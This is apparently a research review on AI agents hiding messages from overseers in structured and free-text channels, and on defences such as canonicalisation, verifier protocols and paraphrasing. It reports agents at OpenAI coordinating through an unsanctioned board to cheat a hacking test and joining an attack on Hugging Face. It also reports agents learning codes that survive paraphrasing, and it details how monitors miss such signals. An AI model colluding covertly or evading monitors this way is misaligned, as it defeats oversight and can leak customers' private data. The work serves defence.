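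Any real advantage could also have an innocent explanation, since extra messages help two agents coordinate even if they mean no harm. In one private message that Nakamura and colleagues give as an example, an agent says which task it will take and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. A fairer comparison would give the same pair an extra channel that everyone else could read.

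In July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated outside any planned collusion experiment while taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each agent was in a separate sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined an attack on the AI model host Hugging Face. The programmer and blogger Willison adds that the board ran on a server meant for software packages and that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt was one of three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

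Compared with a game, the incident is much stronger evidence that agents will coordinate when they are supposed to work alone. But the agents broke the rules by using the channel at all, so the incident is not evidence that agents hide secrets in messages they are allowed to send.

Evidence of hidden signals is harder to collect from deployed systems. Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. This is somewhat reassuring about long calculations, which they found hard to learn, but less so about short messages, which they found easy. A company that kept only a log of valid bookings could not distinguish bookings that carried a good code from honest ones by reading them one at a time.

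### From free text to fixed fields

Most of these experiments used free text, which gives a sender far more choice than a schema does, so the amounts of hidden information they measured do not apply to schema-constrained messages. One of the messages in Tailor and colleagues' experiment was "virtual care here", which has 15 letters. At 4.70 bits per letter it needs 70.5 bits, or somewhat less if the code uses common English spelling patterns. The furniture booking with four carriers can carry at most 40.4 bits, or 11.0 if the sender has to match the honest frequencies assumed earlier. The phrase would take at least two bookings, or seven with perfect concealment.

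Hidden information is probably easier to read in a schema than in prose. Tailor and colleagues' weaker readers failed mainly because they could not extract the symbols from the prose. In a JSON message, each value has its own name, so a receiver that knows the secret is in the van field only has to look there. Codes that use the order of a long list would still require some calculation, but an agent that can run code could do it reliably. Gemini's tendency to restore a likely phrase would not help with an account number, since every digit is as plausible as any other. The agents would need to repeat some digits or add a check digit, which would take up part of the capacity.

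The ability to write hidden messages should also carry over to schemas. Of the tasks tested, the packing problem is the most like a schema, because the sender makes many small choices that the task leaves open and doesn't have to write convincing prose around them. Schulz and colleagues expect hidden reasoning to be feasible in tasks with many such choices and advise monitors to look closely at those tasks. They also found that Claude models often refused to hide information in prose but did not refuse the packing problem. Models that refuse to write a secret message may therefore still comply when the same request looks like a routine planning task.

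The comparison has limits. A model that tries a poor combination in the packing problem as a signal can discard it and report a better one, so the signal need not worsen its answer, but if the shop's agent books van B as a signal, van B comes. The packing problem also offers a long series of choices in a single answer, while a booking may offer only one or two. An agent could spread its calculation over many bookings, but it would have to remember its place between them, and Schulz and colleagues did not test that.

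The detection rates need to be measured again for schema-constrained messages. Motwani and colleagues' overseer and Schulz and colleagues' monitor judged whether a text looked suspicious. That makes sense for prose, where a strange word or odd formatting can give the sender away, but a single booking for van B offers no such clue. A monitor that counts bookings could do much better than one that reads prose. Results from free text could therefore overstate how well some monitors would detect collusion in schema-constrained messages and understate how well others would.

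The effect of incentives should not depend on the format. Motwani and colleagues' argument applies to any channel, and a reward was enough for Dineen and colleagues' agents to build a code from only four fixed sentences. But those sentences were interchangeable, and there was no established pattern of using them. The values in real messages differ slightly in price or convenience, and honest agents have habits in choosing them that a code would disrupt. An experiment could make some values slightly worse for the task and measure how much task quality agents give up to keep using a code.

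The results on collusion without instructions transfer least well to schema-constrained messages, because Zeng and Rudzicz, like Nakamura and colleagues, gave the agents a private free-text channel. A new test could give two agents an ordinary van-booking task, a schema and no other way to communicate. The sender would know a secret that could help the receiver, but neither agent's instructions would mention it. The researchers would check whether the sender's choice of van depends on the secret, and compare the result with a control in which the secret is useless to the receiver.

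Such a test would need many bookings. Suppose the sender chooses van B for 60% of customers who are behind on payments and 40% of the others. If the two groups are equally large, each booking carries 0.03 bits of information about whether the customer is behind. The researchers would need about 95 bookings from each group to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

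## Canonicalisation, or allowing one form for each meaning

A monitor may need dozens or hundreds of bookings to tell a sender using a hidden code from an honest one. A defender can avoid that problem with canonicalisation, which uses a deterministic rule to rewrite all messages with the same meaning into one fixed form before the receiver sees them. For example, if a list always arrives in alphabetical order, the receiver can learn nothing from the order. The defender doesn't need to know the code, or even whether there is one.

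The rewriting has to happen in a program that neither agent controls. The furniture shop could run one between its own agent and the delivery company's. Given the booking with four possible carriers, the program would sort the keys alphabetically, and the items too, since their order doesn't matter for this delivery. It would cut the cost to whole units, which is all the shop's accounts need. If the agent had written "Northway Ltd" or "NORTHWAY", the program would replace it with the one approved name. It would write null for a missing value and fill in the default for any optional field that the agent had left out. The delivery company's agent would then receive this:

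```json
{
  "carrier": "Northway",
  "company": null,
  "cost": 184,
  "gate_code": null,
  "items": ["bench", "chair", "desk", "lamp",
            "mirror", "rug", "shelf", "stool"],
  "note": "Please call on arrival and leave big parcels near the back door."
}
```

Small errors in these rules can leave a channel open. If the program rounded the cost to the nearest whole unit, 184.49 would become 184 and 184.50 would become 185. A sender free to choose the cents could still choose between these two costs, and so send one bit. Cutting off the cents gives 184 in both cases.

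The program also has to finish rewriting the message before the validator checks it. *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (2026) cites validating first as a catalogued software weakness. If the shop allowed only costs below 200 and the program rounded them after the check, a cost of 199.60 would pass and then be sent as 200.

### What RFC 8785 leaves alone

Engineers already have a common method for part of this work, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman describe in *RFC 8785*. Several open-source programs implement it. An RFC is a numbered document in which engineers publish specifications for the internet, and this one is informational, not an official standard. A program that follows the scheme removes the spaces between elements, sorts the keys of every object, including objects inside other objects, and writes each number in a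 single way.

Rundgren and colleagues designed the scheme for digital signatures and for hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Both depend on the exact characters of a message, so two parties who hold the same data need a way to produce the same text. The scheme works regardless of what the data mean, so it leaves many free choices in place.

| Two ways of writing something | After RFC 8785 |
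|---|---|
| Keys in two different orders | Identical |
| 4.50 and 4.5 | Identical |
| A list with the lamp first and one with the desk first | Still different |
| The strings "055" and "55" | Still different |
| The same time with and without ".000" for the milliseconds | Still different |
| Null and an empty string | Still different |
| 184.37 and 184.38 | Still different |

The canonicalisation scheme keeps about 16 significant digits of each number. If the schema accepted any number as a cost, 2⁴⁵ different values between 184 and 185 would remain distinct, so the digits after the decimal point alone could carry 45 bits.

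The requirements of signatures and confinement conflict in one respect. Some parsers convert a date into an internal format and later write it out in a different style. Rundgren and colleagues treat this as an error, because the changed text no longer matches the signature, and they require programs to preserve strings exactly. A defender against hidden signals instead wants to write every date in one style, however the sender wrote it.

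The canonical text may not reach the receiver. In most signature schemes, a program produces it only to compute the signature, and the receiver gets the original message. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the responses of language-model services, uses RFC 8785 in this way, so a response still passes the signature check if its keys arrive in another order. The receiver can see that order and read a signal from it. To close the channel, the shop's program has to deliver the canonical text instead of the original. It should keep the original for the monitor, since an odd key order is good evidence against the sender.

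Signing also has to come after rewriting, because cutting off the cents changes the data and would invalidate any signature the agent had already made. If the program signs the rewritten booking, the agent also can't hide bits in the signature the way the sender did in Simmons's missile example.

### From 40.4 bits to 2

Before any rewriting, the free choices in the furniture booking could carry 40.4 bits. The residual capacity (what is left after a defence) falls with each step.

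| Step | Bits removed | Bits left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sort the six keys | 9.5 | 30.9 |
| Sort the eight items | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| Cut off the cents | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Write null for both missing values | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Remove the note | 5.0 | 2.0 |

RFC 8785 covers only the key-sorting step and would leave more than three quarters of the capacity for hidden information. The other steps depend on facts that no general standard could contain because they are specific to this delivery, such as the precision of the shop's accounts.

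With 7 bits per booking, a sender needs six bookings instead of one to leak a 12-digit account number, and with 2 bits it needs 20. The remaining 2 bits come from the choice among four equally good carriers.

The reduction is less impressive against a sender that wants to stay undetected. Under the honest habits assumed earlier, such a sender couldn't use the two orderings anyway and could hide only 11.0 bits per booking. Canonicalisation lowers that to 4.3 bits, and removing the note lowers it to 2. Nearly all of the first drop comes from the cents. Honest bookings spread these evenly, so a monitor could not have detected data hidden there. Canonicalisation also works from the first booking, raises no false alarms and needs no record of honest traffic.

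### Order and digits that carry meaning

One might argue that canonicalisation can close the channel completely. A schema has a limited number of fields, so a defender can list every free choice it permits, and trusted code can remove them all before delivery. The message then contains only what the task requires, and a sender that can't influence that content can't use it as a signal.

However, the same field can be free in one booking but not in another, depending on the task. If the driver loads the van in the order of the list, alphabetical sorting puts the bench in first, even if the customer needs it unloaded first. Metere gives two examples of agents sending images whose order matters, the pages of a chart presentation and screenshots taken over time. His design keeps the order of images that a trusted program has signed and sorts all others by their hashes.

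The shop could mark each list in its schema as ordered or unordered. For an ordered list, the trusted program might work out the order itself, for instance by looking up each item's weight and putting the heaviest first. If it can't, the agent has to choose, and the order of the eight items can again carry up to 15.3 bits, or fewer if only some orders are practical.

Digits raise the same difficulty. The minutes in a pickup time are unnecessary if the van comes at some point during the hour, but they matter if the depot has a separate slot every ten minutes. Every digit of an account number matters. Rundgren and colleagues tell designers to store very long or very precise numbers as strings, which their scheme leaves unchanged.

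When the program removes an order that mattered, the driver complains, but when it leaves a free choice in place, the bookings keep working and nobody notices. Over time this would tend to push designers towards rules that leave choices open.

### Choices of wording

A table of synonyms could remove the five word choices in the booking's note, for instance by always replacing "kindly" with "please". But the agent could still encode another bit in whether it mentions the parcels or the phone call first.

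Metere tested this kind of rule in a filter for agents' outgoing messages. An early stage strips invisible characters, replaces letters that look like ordinary ones, and standardises the spacing and the order of JSON keys. RFC 8785 requires programs to preserve invisible and lookalike characters, so a defender has to add the step that strips or replaces them. A later stage maps synonyms, contractions and active or passive sentences to one chosen form.

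For each hiding place, he wrote one program that hid a random secret in a harmless message and another that knew the encoding and tried to read the secret from whatever the filter let through. He ran 20 trials of each under two settings. By default, the filter makes only the changes he considers lossless and blocks obvious credentials, while the other stages just record what they would have done. Under full enforcement, every stage acts.

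| Hiding place | Capacity removed by default | Capacity removed under full enforcement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Order of JSON keys | 100% | 100% |
| Invisible characters | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% |
| Number of spaces | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonym | 0% | 100% |
| Block of base64 text | 0% | 100% |

The default setting flagged every message that used one of the three open channels, but still delivered it with the secret intact. Metere chose this default because a filter that enforced everything from the start would also damage legitimate code, tables and attachments. An operator is supposed to watch the records for a while and then switch on the stricter stages. Until then, a sender can freely hide information in its choice of synonyms unless somebody reads the flags and acts on them.

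In a separate test with 40 trials per method, the wording stage alone reduced the receiver's accuracy to 51.6%, about chance. The methods were synonyms carrying one or two bits per word, contractions, and the choice between active and passive sentences.

Metere ran these tests on a filter made by his own company, Enclawed, and chose the encoders that it had to defeat. The results are reasonable evidence that the stages work as designed on the codes they target, but much weaker evidence that they would work on a code designed to avoid the synonym table. Metere says that no finite set of rules can cover every habit of phrasing and clause order, so he offers a second stage that rewords the whole message with a language model.

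The filter also inspects only message text. Metere says structured interactive blocks and envelope data don't pass through it and need their own checks. His result for JSON keys therefore applies to JSON that an agent sends as text, and a system that passes tool calls by another route would need the same rules there.

The shop could avoid most of this by turning the delivery note into fields, one for whether to call on arrival and another for where to leave large parcels. The customer's instructions would determine both values, and the agent would have no wording to choose.

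### Tasks with one right answer

Canonicalisation is strongest when the task determines every remaining value. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*. The sender, a small open model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read an incident report and had to direct it to one of 16 routes, one for each combination of four fault types and four severity levels. The report also contained administrative details the receiver didn't need, and one bit of these was the secret. The sender wrote a few lines stating the fault, the severity and a short summary.

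To leak the secret bit, a compromised version of the sender generated up to 16 ordinary responses and sent the first whose text matched the bit under a public rule. A reader who knew the rule recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The compromised sender chose the right route 98.60% of the time, compared with 98.90% for the honest version.

Monitors that checked the structure, characters or predictability of single messages did no better than chance. A monitor given the selection rule did well once it could combine 16 messages, with an AUROC of 0.972. When Pandey and colleagues changed the sender so that its messages closely followed the honest distribution, that monitor's AUROC fell to 0.540, but a reader could still recover the secret in 97.7% of rounds.

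They then placed a canonicaliser in front of the receiver, which read the route from the sender's text and passed on one fixed string for that route, or a single rejection string if it found no valid route. Recovery of the secret fell to 49.95%. The receiver's decisions didn't change in any of 57,344 comparisons, because the receiver had never used the rest of the text.

The fall in recovery is unsurprising on its own, since the code depended on the exact text and the canonicaliser discarded that text. A more general result is a limit on any code the sender might use instead. If the route is correct, the incident alone determines the string, so the string can't reveal anything further about the secret. The sender can leak only by choosing a wrong route. For a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the route, Pandey and colleagues prove that

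leak per message ≤ 2ε bits,

where ε is the share of messages with a wrong route. Here ε was 1.40%, so the limit is 0.028 bits. It holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. A sender that wanted to leak more would have to make more mistakes, and one that misrouted a tenth of all incidents could still leak no more than 0.2 bits per message.

The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, but the limit is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on either. It requires a defender who knows ε, which means checking a sample of routes against the right answers, and a receiver that can work from the route alone. If a repair team has to read the summary, the free text must be restored, and Pandey and colleagues' limit doesn't cover messages that include it.

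### Breaking ties between good answers

More than one carrier would be right for the shop's booking. Sorting, rounding and merging names can't remove this semantic choice, because Northway and its three competitors are different companies.

The usual fix is to take the choice away from the sending agent. The trusted program could apply a fixed rule, such as using the first acceptable carrier in alphabetical order. If all four are acceptable, the rule always gives the same result, and the hidden channel's capacity falls to zero. But one company then gets all the work, which the shop may not want if it relies on having four carriers. Taking the carriers in turn would spread the bookings without letting the agent choose.

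The program could also use public randomness, meaning random numbers that anyone can check and neither agent can choose. For example, it could take a number that an independent service publishes at fixed times, divide it by four and use the remainder to pick the carrier. The receiver would then see all four carriers equally often, but the variation would come from the service and contain no information about the customer.

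This works only if the sender gets a single draw. An agent that could withdraw and resubmit a booking would get the carrier it wanted in four attempts on average, and so could still send 2 hidden bits. Tailor warns about such repeated draws and proposes tying each random number to a position in the conversation.

Either method requires someone other than the sender to know which answers are acceptable. If the shop's agent supplies the list of available carriers, it can name only the one it wants and leave no tie to break. To prevent this, the program would have to get quotes from the carriers itself and have a rule for comparing them. That is practical for deliveries and resembles Lampson's purchase order, but it means that ordinary software makes a decision the shop had given to its agent.

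Many tasks don't allow this. If an agent divides a software project among a team or decides what to offer in a negotiation, there may be a very large number of good answers, and finding even one of them is the reason for using an agent. Checking that a plan works is often much easier than listing all the plans that would work equally well.

Partial knowledge of which values are interchangeable still helps. If the program can identify only two of the four carriers as interchangeable, it can replace one with the other whenever both are available. The receiver then sees three possible carriers instead of four, and the capacity falls from 2 bits to 1.58.

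### Tailor's verifier-bound protocol

Tailor combines canonicalisation with tie-breaking and adds a way to prove that the sender followed the rules. Each message travels in an envelope with its metadata, tool calls, timing information and any actions it triggers. A program called the verifier puts the envelope into canonical form and then makes six checks.

| Check | What the envelope must show |
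|---|---|
| Policy | It follows the agreed version of the rules |
| Randomness | Its random numbers come from the public schedule |
| History | It contains a matching fingerprint of the conversation so far |
| Content | Its meaning fits a small set of permitted values |
| Form | Its keys, numbers and tool calls are in canonical form |
| Proof | A cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation ties these facts together |

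If any check fails, the verifier rejects the whole envelope. The check on history matters because software sometimes edits a message after approval, for instance to translate it or remove a name. Such an edit could bring back a free choice, and the fingerprint of the next message would then not match.

The protocol doesn't promise that nothing leaks. It provides a limit in the form of a sum:

I(S; T | A, P) ≤ Σₜ I(S; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σₜ rₜ.

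The left side is the number of bits that the accepted messages T reveal about the secret S to someone who already knows the permitted information A and the public random numbers P. On the right, Zₜ is the content of message t after it is reduced to permitted values, and Cₜ is everything already known at that point. The term rₜ is an allowance for channels that the verifier doesn't fully close, such as timing and effects on the surrounding system. If the carrier can leak 2 bits per booking and the shop allows 1 more for timing, 100 bookings can leak at most 300 bits.

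The theorem assumes that the allowance is large enough. An operator that overlooked a channel or guessed too low would get a limit that looked exact but was wrong. The same caveat applies to any count of free choices, including the 40.4 bits for the furniture booking.

When colluding agents can still choose freely among M valid answers, they can leak at most log₂ M bits, because M equally likely secrets contain only that much information. Tailor gives log₂ M as a lower bound, which can hold only as an equality, when the receiver makes no mistakes. With four secrets and one error in 100, the leak is 1.90 bits, slightly below the bound of 2 bits. Even with this correction, canonical form alone does nothing to reduce the leak.

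### What Tailor measured

Tailor compared several weaker defences by a decoder's mean advantage over blind guessing. The advantage was 0.315 for raw messages and the same when a program only logged them. Cleaning up the messages reduced it to 0.181, and requiring them to fit a schema reduced it to 0.000. Agents also completed more tasks exactly right with the schema (83%) than with raw messages (63%).

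The schema result is in tension with Tailor's main conclusion that narrow formats are not enough without a verifier and proofs. The schema already averaged zero, which no defence could improve on, and his comparison doesn't include the full protocol. The measurements therefore give no reason to prefer the protocol to a plain schema.

In theory, a schema that permits four equally good carriers leaves room for 2 bits of hidden information, however strict it is. A score of zero may mean that the schemas in these tests left few such choices, that the senders didn't exploit them, or that the decoder missed the signal. Tailor cautions that a measured advantage is evidence about the decoders he tried, not a proof. A fixed format can still carry a code, as when Dineen and colleagues' agents built one from four ready-made sentences.

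The choice of models may explain part of the difference. Tailor's language-model tests used small open models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Dineen and colleagues' best results came from a leading commercial model that earned a reward when the secret got through. A schema that stops a small model from passing a secret may not stop a large model that is rewarded for doing so.

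Results by type of task fit the theory better. The decoder advantage was 0.345 for both planning and negotiation, where many answers can be equally good, but only 0.024 for summarising. Tailor doesn't state which defence was active when he measured these values. A strong defence may have failed on planning and negotiation, or undefended agents may merely leak most on those tasks.

He also ran a search program that tried many codes and kept those that leaked the most without spoiling the task. Its highest decoder advantage was 0.05. The same tests produced a worst-case leakage estimate of 2.585 bits, which is log₂ 6, the most that a choice among six options can carry. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an advantage of 0.05 amounts to about 0.01 bits if the six secrets are equally likely and the errors are evenly spread. The two figures may come from different runs, or the estimate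 may count what a sender could encode rather than what the decoder recovered.

When every message needed a full proof, the median delay was 27.5 seconds per message, so ten messages would take more than four and a half minutes. The shop could probably accept this for a booking sent hours before the van, but not for a live negotiation. For such cases, Tailor suggests proving only every sixth message. The verifier still checks the others, with a median delay of a third of a millisecond, but has no proof that the sender produced them according to the rules.

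A defender can skip the proofs when its own program can make the decision. If the shop's program collects the quotes and breaks the tie, the agent has nothing to prove about the carrier. Proofs are useful when the sender has to do the computation itself, for instance because the delivery company won't let the shop's program see its prices.

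## Paraphrasing messages before they are delivered

Sorting and rounding cannot put the delivery note into a fixed form, and a table of synonyms covers only the words listed in it. The shop could turn the note into fields, but agents often have to explain things that nobody planned a field for, such as why a delivery failed. Paraphrasing is the usual defence for such free text. A language model that neither agent controls rewrites the text in its own words and passes on only the new version, just as the wartime censor changed "dead" to "deceased". If the shop's agent writes "Please call on arrival and leave big parcels near the back door", the driver might receive "Phone when you get there. Large parcels go by the rear entrance." The sender's five word choices could have carried 5 bits, but the paraphraser has replaced them with its own.

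Paraphrasing as a defence depends on three assumptions. The secret must be in the wording rather than the meaning, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The agents must be unable to adapt to the paraphraser, or they may find differences in wording that it leaves in place. The paraphrase must also keep everything the task needs.

### Three bits per kilobyte

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, estimated how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They were worried about a model that hides steps of its reasoning in the wording of an answer and reads them back later, but the same calculation applies to messages between two agents. Because models of the time were poor at hiding information, they wrote programs that hid random bits in answers with help from language models, then tried to recover the bits after paraphrasing. They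 reasoned that if little information survived even with the strongest schemes they could build, a model would probably do no better.

The experiments used 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions. Most of the programs that hid information relied on GPT-4, while the paraphraser was GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model. One version of the paraphraser received only the answer, while the other also received the question and kept only what was relevant to it.

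Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. For comparison, a Llama 2 model's answers to general instructions had an average entropy of 783 bits each. Only the schemes that damaged answer quality the most got more than 1 bit through.

At that rate, the shop's 64-character note would carry 0.19 bits instead of 5, and sending a 12-digit account number would take more than 200 bookings. But the answers in the experiment were typically around a thousand characters long, so the rate may not hold for short notes.

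Even when the average leak is small, some messages can also get through intact. Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from the share of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly, and treated all the others as completely scrambled. If 5% of 30-bit messages survive, the capacity is 1.2 bits per answer. A capacity that low can therefore mean that one answer in 20 delivers all 30 bits, which is more than enough for a gate code.

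The paraphraser has to be a model that cannot read the hidden message, since one that could might carry it over into the new text. Roger and Greenblatt therefore wanted a weaker model that the defender trusts. On the maths questions, the weaker model's paraphrases kept almost all the advantage that GPT-4's explanations had over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own. At 2023 prices, paraphrasing added about 5% to the cost of an answer and 50% to the waiting time. Roger and Greenblatt warn that paraphrasing could reduce quality too much if the best models become far more capable than the best model that cannot hide information.

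A weak paraphraser may also copy hidden content that it fails to recognise. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each spot an n-bit message independently with probability q. The message gets through when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser does not, so about nq(1 − q) bits survive on average. For n = 30 and q = 1/2, that is 7.5 bits. To counter this, Roger and Greenblatt had a model score how suspicious each answer looked and penalised the most suspicious ones. This ruled out the most blatant schemes, but one that avoided looking odd still got 2 bits through on average.

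### Signals in the meaning

A faithful paraphrase, like canonical form, preserves a message's meaning, so it also preserves any information hidden in the choice of meaning. For example, if a customer is equally happy to have parcels left at the back door or the side door, the shop's agent can use that choice to send one bit. The paraphrase must still tell the driver which door to use, so the bit gets through.

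The same pattern appears in the reasoning that models write before they answer. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) tested four models on two sets of questions and found that signals carried by the content survived a meaning-preserving paraphrase better than signals carried by particular words. When they told the paraphraser which kind of content to flatten, the share of hidden messages that survived intact fell by 58 to 72 percentage points, to between 20% and 41%. A real defender would first have to guess what to flatten.

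The choice of paraphraser also mattered a great deal. When Zhou and May replaced it with a different model, recovery rose by as much as 29 points in one case and fell by 38 in another. A defender therefore can't assume that test results for one paraphraser apply to another.

Anwar and colleagues offer a way to train a paraphraser without knowing the code. Their steganographic gap measures how much more a message helps its receiver than it helps a reader who lacks the code, and they trained a paraphraser to narrow it. The paraphraser can do this by removing the information that only the receiver could use, or by making it usable to the other reader too. The second outcome is welcome if the defender is inspecting its own model's reasoning, but it would be harmful in a delivery note, because the paraphrase would reveal to the delivery company in plain English that the customer is behind on payments.

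Paraphrasing achieved little in Tailor's comparison of defences, reducing the decoder advantage from 0.315 for raw messages to 0.241. Signals outside the wording may also explain this result.

The boundary between wording and meaning is unclear. In one game run by Dineen and colleagues, updates that stood for two different secrets differed mainly in whether they described a team of investigators as assigned or as at work. Most readers would overlook the difference. A paraphraser that keeps the distinction also keeps the signal, but dropping the distinction may change a fact.

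Training can push agents towards signals that survive paraphrasing. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew and colleagues' agents came to collude as a way of earning reward. Dineen and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that hidden codes can withstand paraphrasing when training has optimised them against it. If training includes the paraphraser, it rewards whatever signals get through, so agents don't need to understand the difference between wording and meaning.

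### Agents that learn through the paraphraser

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that the defender moves last, training the paraphraser after the model's weights are fixed. They therefore left out schemes that exploit a particular paraphraser's weaknesses, since the defender could remove those weaknesses with further training. Their 3 bits per kilobyte is an estimate for agents that do not adapt. But agents with fixed weights can still learn from their memory of earlier exchanges.

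Dineen and colleagues tested this in the monitored task where agents write their own messages. The sender works for a security company and writes a short summary of a public incident report. Only the sender knows which of four connections is malicious, and it has instructions to keep that confidential. The receiver works for a customer and chooses one connection to block, and the team scores if the choice is right. After 60 rounds, ten pairs of Sol agents got 158 of 160 final choices right, or 98.8%.

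A separate Sol agent, which saw only the public report and the message, then reworded those final summaries. The receivers kept their memories of the original wording. Their accuracy fell to 45%, and the drop was statistically significant in nine of the ten games. If the errors are evenly spread, the information per message fell from about 1.9 bits to 0.14. The lower figure is so small because guessing alone would get 25% right. Sending a 12-digit account number would take at least 290 messages at the lower rate, compared with 22 at the higher one.

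The result was very different when the paraphraser was used from the start. In three new games, it reworded every message, and neither agent was told. The sender's memory contained its original messages, while the receiver's contained the reworded ones. Dineen and colleagues compared each game with one that had the same sequence of secrets but no rewording.

| Pair | Final accuracy without rewriting | Final accuracy with rewriting | Bits per message with rewriting |
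|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 100% | 87.5% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 100% | 87.5% | 1.26 |

The bit counts again assume that errors are evenly spread. By this measure, the pairs that learned with the paraphraser in place conveyed six to nine times as much information as the established pairs did when they first encountered it. Paraphrasing still slowed them down, since all three pairs were behind the comparison games at round 20.

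The reworded messages contained the information, but the receivers needed experience from earlier rounds to read it. When Dineen and colleagues replaced the reworded message with a standard reply, the receivers got four or five of 16 choices right, about what they would get by guessing. When the receivers had the reworded message but no memory of earlier rounds, they got between zero and six right.

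These are only three games, with 16 final choices in each. Guessing would produce 12 or more correct choices about one time in 26,000, so there is little doubt that each pair learned something. The games provide much weaker evidence about how many other pairs would learn. If only 37% of pairs could do it, three out of three would still succeed one time in 20. All three pairs also used the same model and the same public report, so the result shows that agents can learn through a paraphraser but doesn't measure how often they do.

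It is easy to see why they can. Suppose two notes mean the same to the driver, and the paraphraser's version contains the word "phone" 70% of the time for one and 30% of the time for the other. A receiver that notices the word learns

1 − H(0.3) = 0.12 bits per note.

The capacity is zero only if the paraphraser produces each possible output with the same probability for both notes. Canonicalisation guarantees this whenever the notes are equivalent under its rules, because it converts both to the same text. A language model does not guarantee it, and feedback helps the agents discover which differences between notes still affect the output.

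The choice of paraphraser may have helped the hidden information survive. Dineen and colleagues used another copy of Sol, the model that wrote and read the messages, whereas Roger and Greenblatt call for a weaker model that cannot follow the code. Copies of a model process text in similar ways and may preserve the same small distinctions. An unrelated or weaker paraphraser might have removed more of the signal, but perhaps also introduced more factual errors. The three games included no other paraphraser, so their results can't settle this.

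A defender could try to stop the agents from adapting. The drop to 45% suggests that an unexpected change of wording disrupts an established code, so switching between unrelated paraphrasers might keep the agents from settling on a code. The defender could also withhold feedback on whether the agents' guesses were right, if the task allows it.

Shortening the agents' memories looks less promising. Sol receivers with only the latest eight rounds in memory still got 95.6% of the choices right on unparaphrased messages. That test measured how well they read a finished code. Dineen and colleagues did not test whether agents with eight rounds of memory could build one, with or without a paraphraser.

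### What the task loses

Dineen and colleagues also checked whether the reworded summaries were still accurate. They judged that only 28 of the 160 final rewrites preserved the facts of an original that the public report supported. In 45 of the others, logs described as available or waiting for review became logs under active review. A customer who read that might wait for findings from a review that nobody had started.

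The figure of 28 somewhat understates how well the paraphraser did. At least 42 of the original summaries already claimed that a review was under way, which the report did not support, so no rewrite of those could qualify. Even with those excluded, only 28 of at most 118 rewrites qualified. A language model helped review the rewrites after the experiment, and another reviewer might judge some of them differently.

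The paraphraser seems to have disrupted the code even when it got the facts right. With the 28 accurate rewrites, the receivers made only 12 correct choices (43%), compared with all 28 when they saw the original wording. That is close to the 45% for all the rewrites, so a careful paraphraser might disrupt an established code about as well as a careless one. In the three games with rewriting throughout, only ten of the 48 final rewrites were accurate, and the receivers chose correctly on nine of those ten. Accurate paraphrasing evidently did not remove the signal once the agents had adapted, though ten messages from two pairs are very thin evidence.

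How much paraphrasing reduces quality depends on the text. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, it lowered an automated judge's scores for answers to general instructions by 8%, while the loss on maths questions was very small. They expect paraphrasing to do little harm when a large model mainly contributes a clear insight, and more when the exact wording matters, as in poetry.

Errors also build up when a message passes through several agents. In an experiment reported by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly. The share of questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. The test was harsher than ordinary paraphrasing, because the instructions asked for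 changes of style, such as humour or a version for teenagers, and the model is now old. But a plan that passes along a chain of eight agents, with a paraphraser between each pair, faces the same problem.

The effect on a complete task can be severe. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a test with ChatDev, a system in which agents with roles such as programmer and tester write software by exchanging messages.

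| Messages between the agents | Runs that passed, out of 40 |
|---|---:|
| Delivered unchanged | 15 |
| Paraphrased without context | 4 |
| Paraphrased with context | 3 |

If paraphrasing made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 15 and 4 would appear less than one time in 100. The difference between 4 and 3 is not meaningful, so there is no evidence here that giving the paraphraser the context helped. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that residual channels persist, so the loss did not bring complete protection.

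Software is probably close to the worst case for paraphrasing, because a program can fail if two agents use slightly different names for the same function. A newer paraphraser might do better. A defender could also leave code unchanged and reword only the discussion around it, but the secret could then be hidden in the code.

### Numbers and fixed values have no synonyms

Structured messages contain many such exempt parts. In the furniture booking, the wording of the note accounts for only 5 of the 40.4 bits. Paraphrasing works because language has many ways to express one meaning, but the schema permits only one form of each carrier's name, and replacing "Northway" with another valid value would book a different company.

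Roger and Greenblatt discuss similar cases in text and computer code. If an agent illustrates an idea with an example, a weak paraphraser can reword the example but may be unable to produce another that works as well. In a more extreme case, an agent picks a large prime number for use in encryption. The paraphraser might detect that the choice could hide information but still be unable to find another prime. A free choice among primes of 1,024 binary digits could carry more than 1,000 bits.

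Swapping two function calls would destroy any signal in their order, but the paraphraser may not understand the program well enough to know whether the swap is safe. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising choices that are hard to paraphrase, for instance by expecting primes to come from a common cryptographic library and examples to be the first ones given in a standard reference work. In effect, the sender must make the canonical choice where the defender cannot supply one.

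### Random noise in numeric fields

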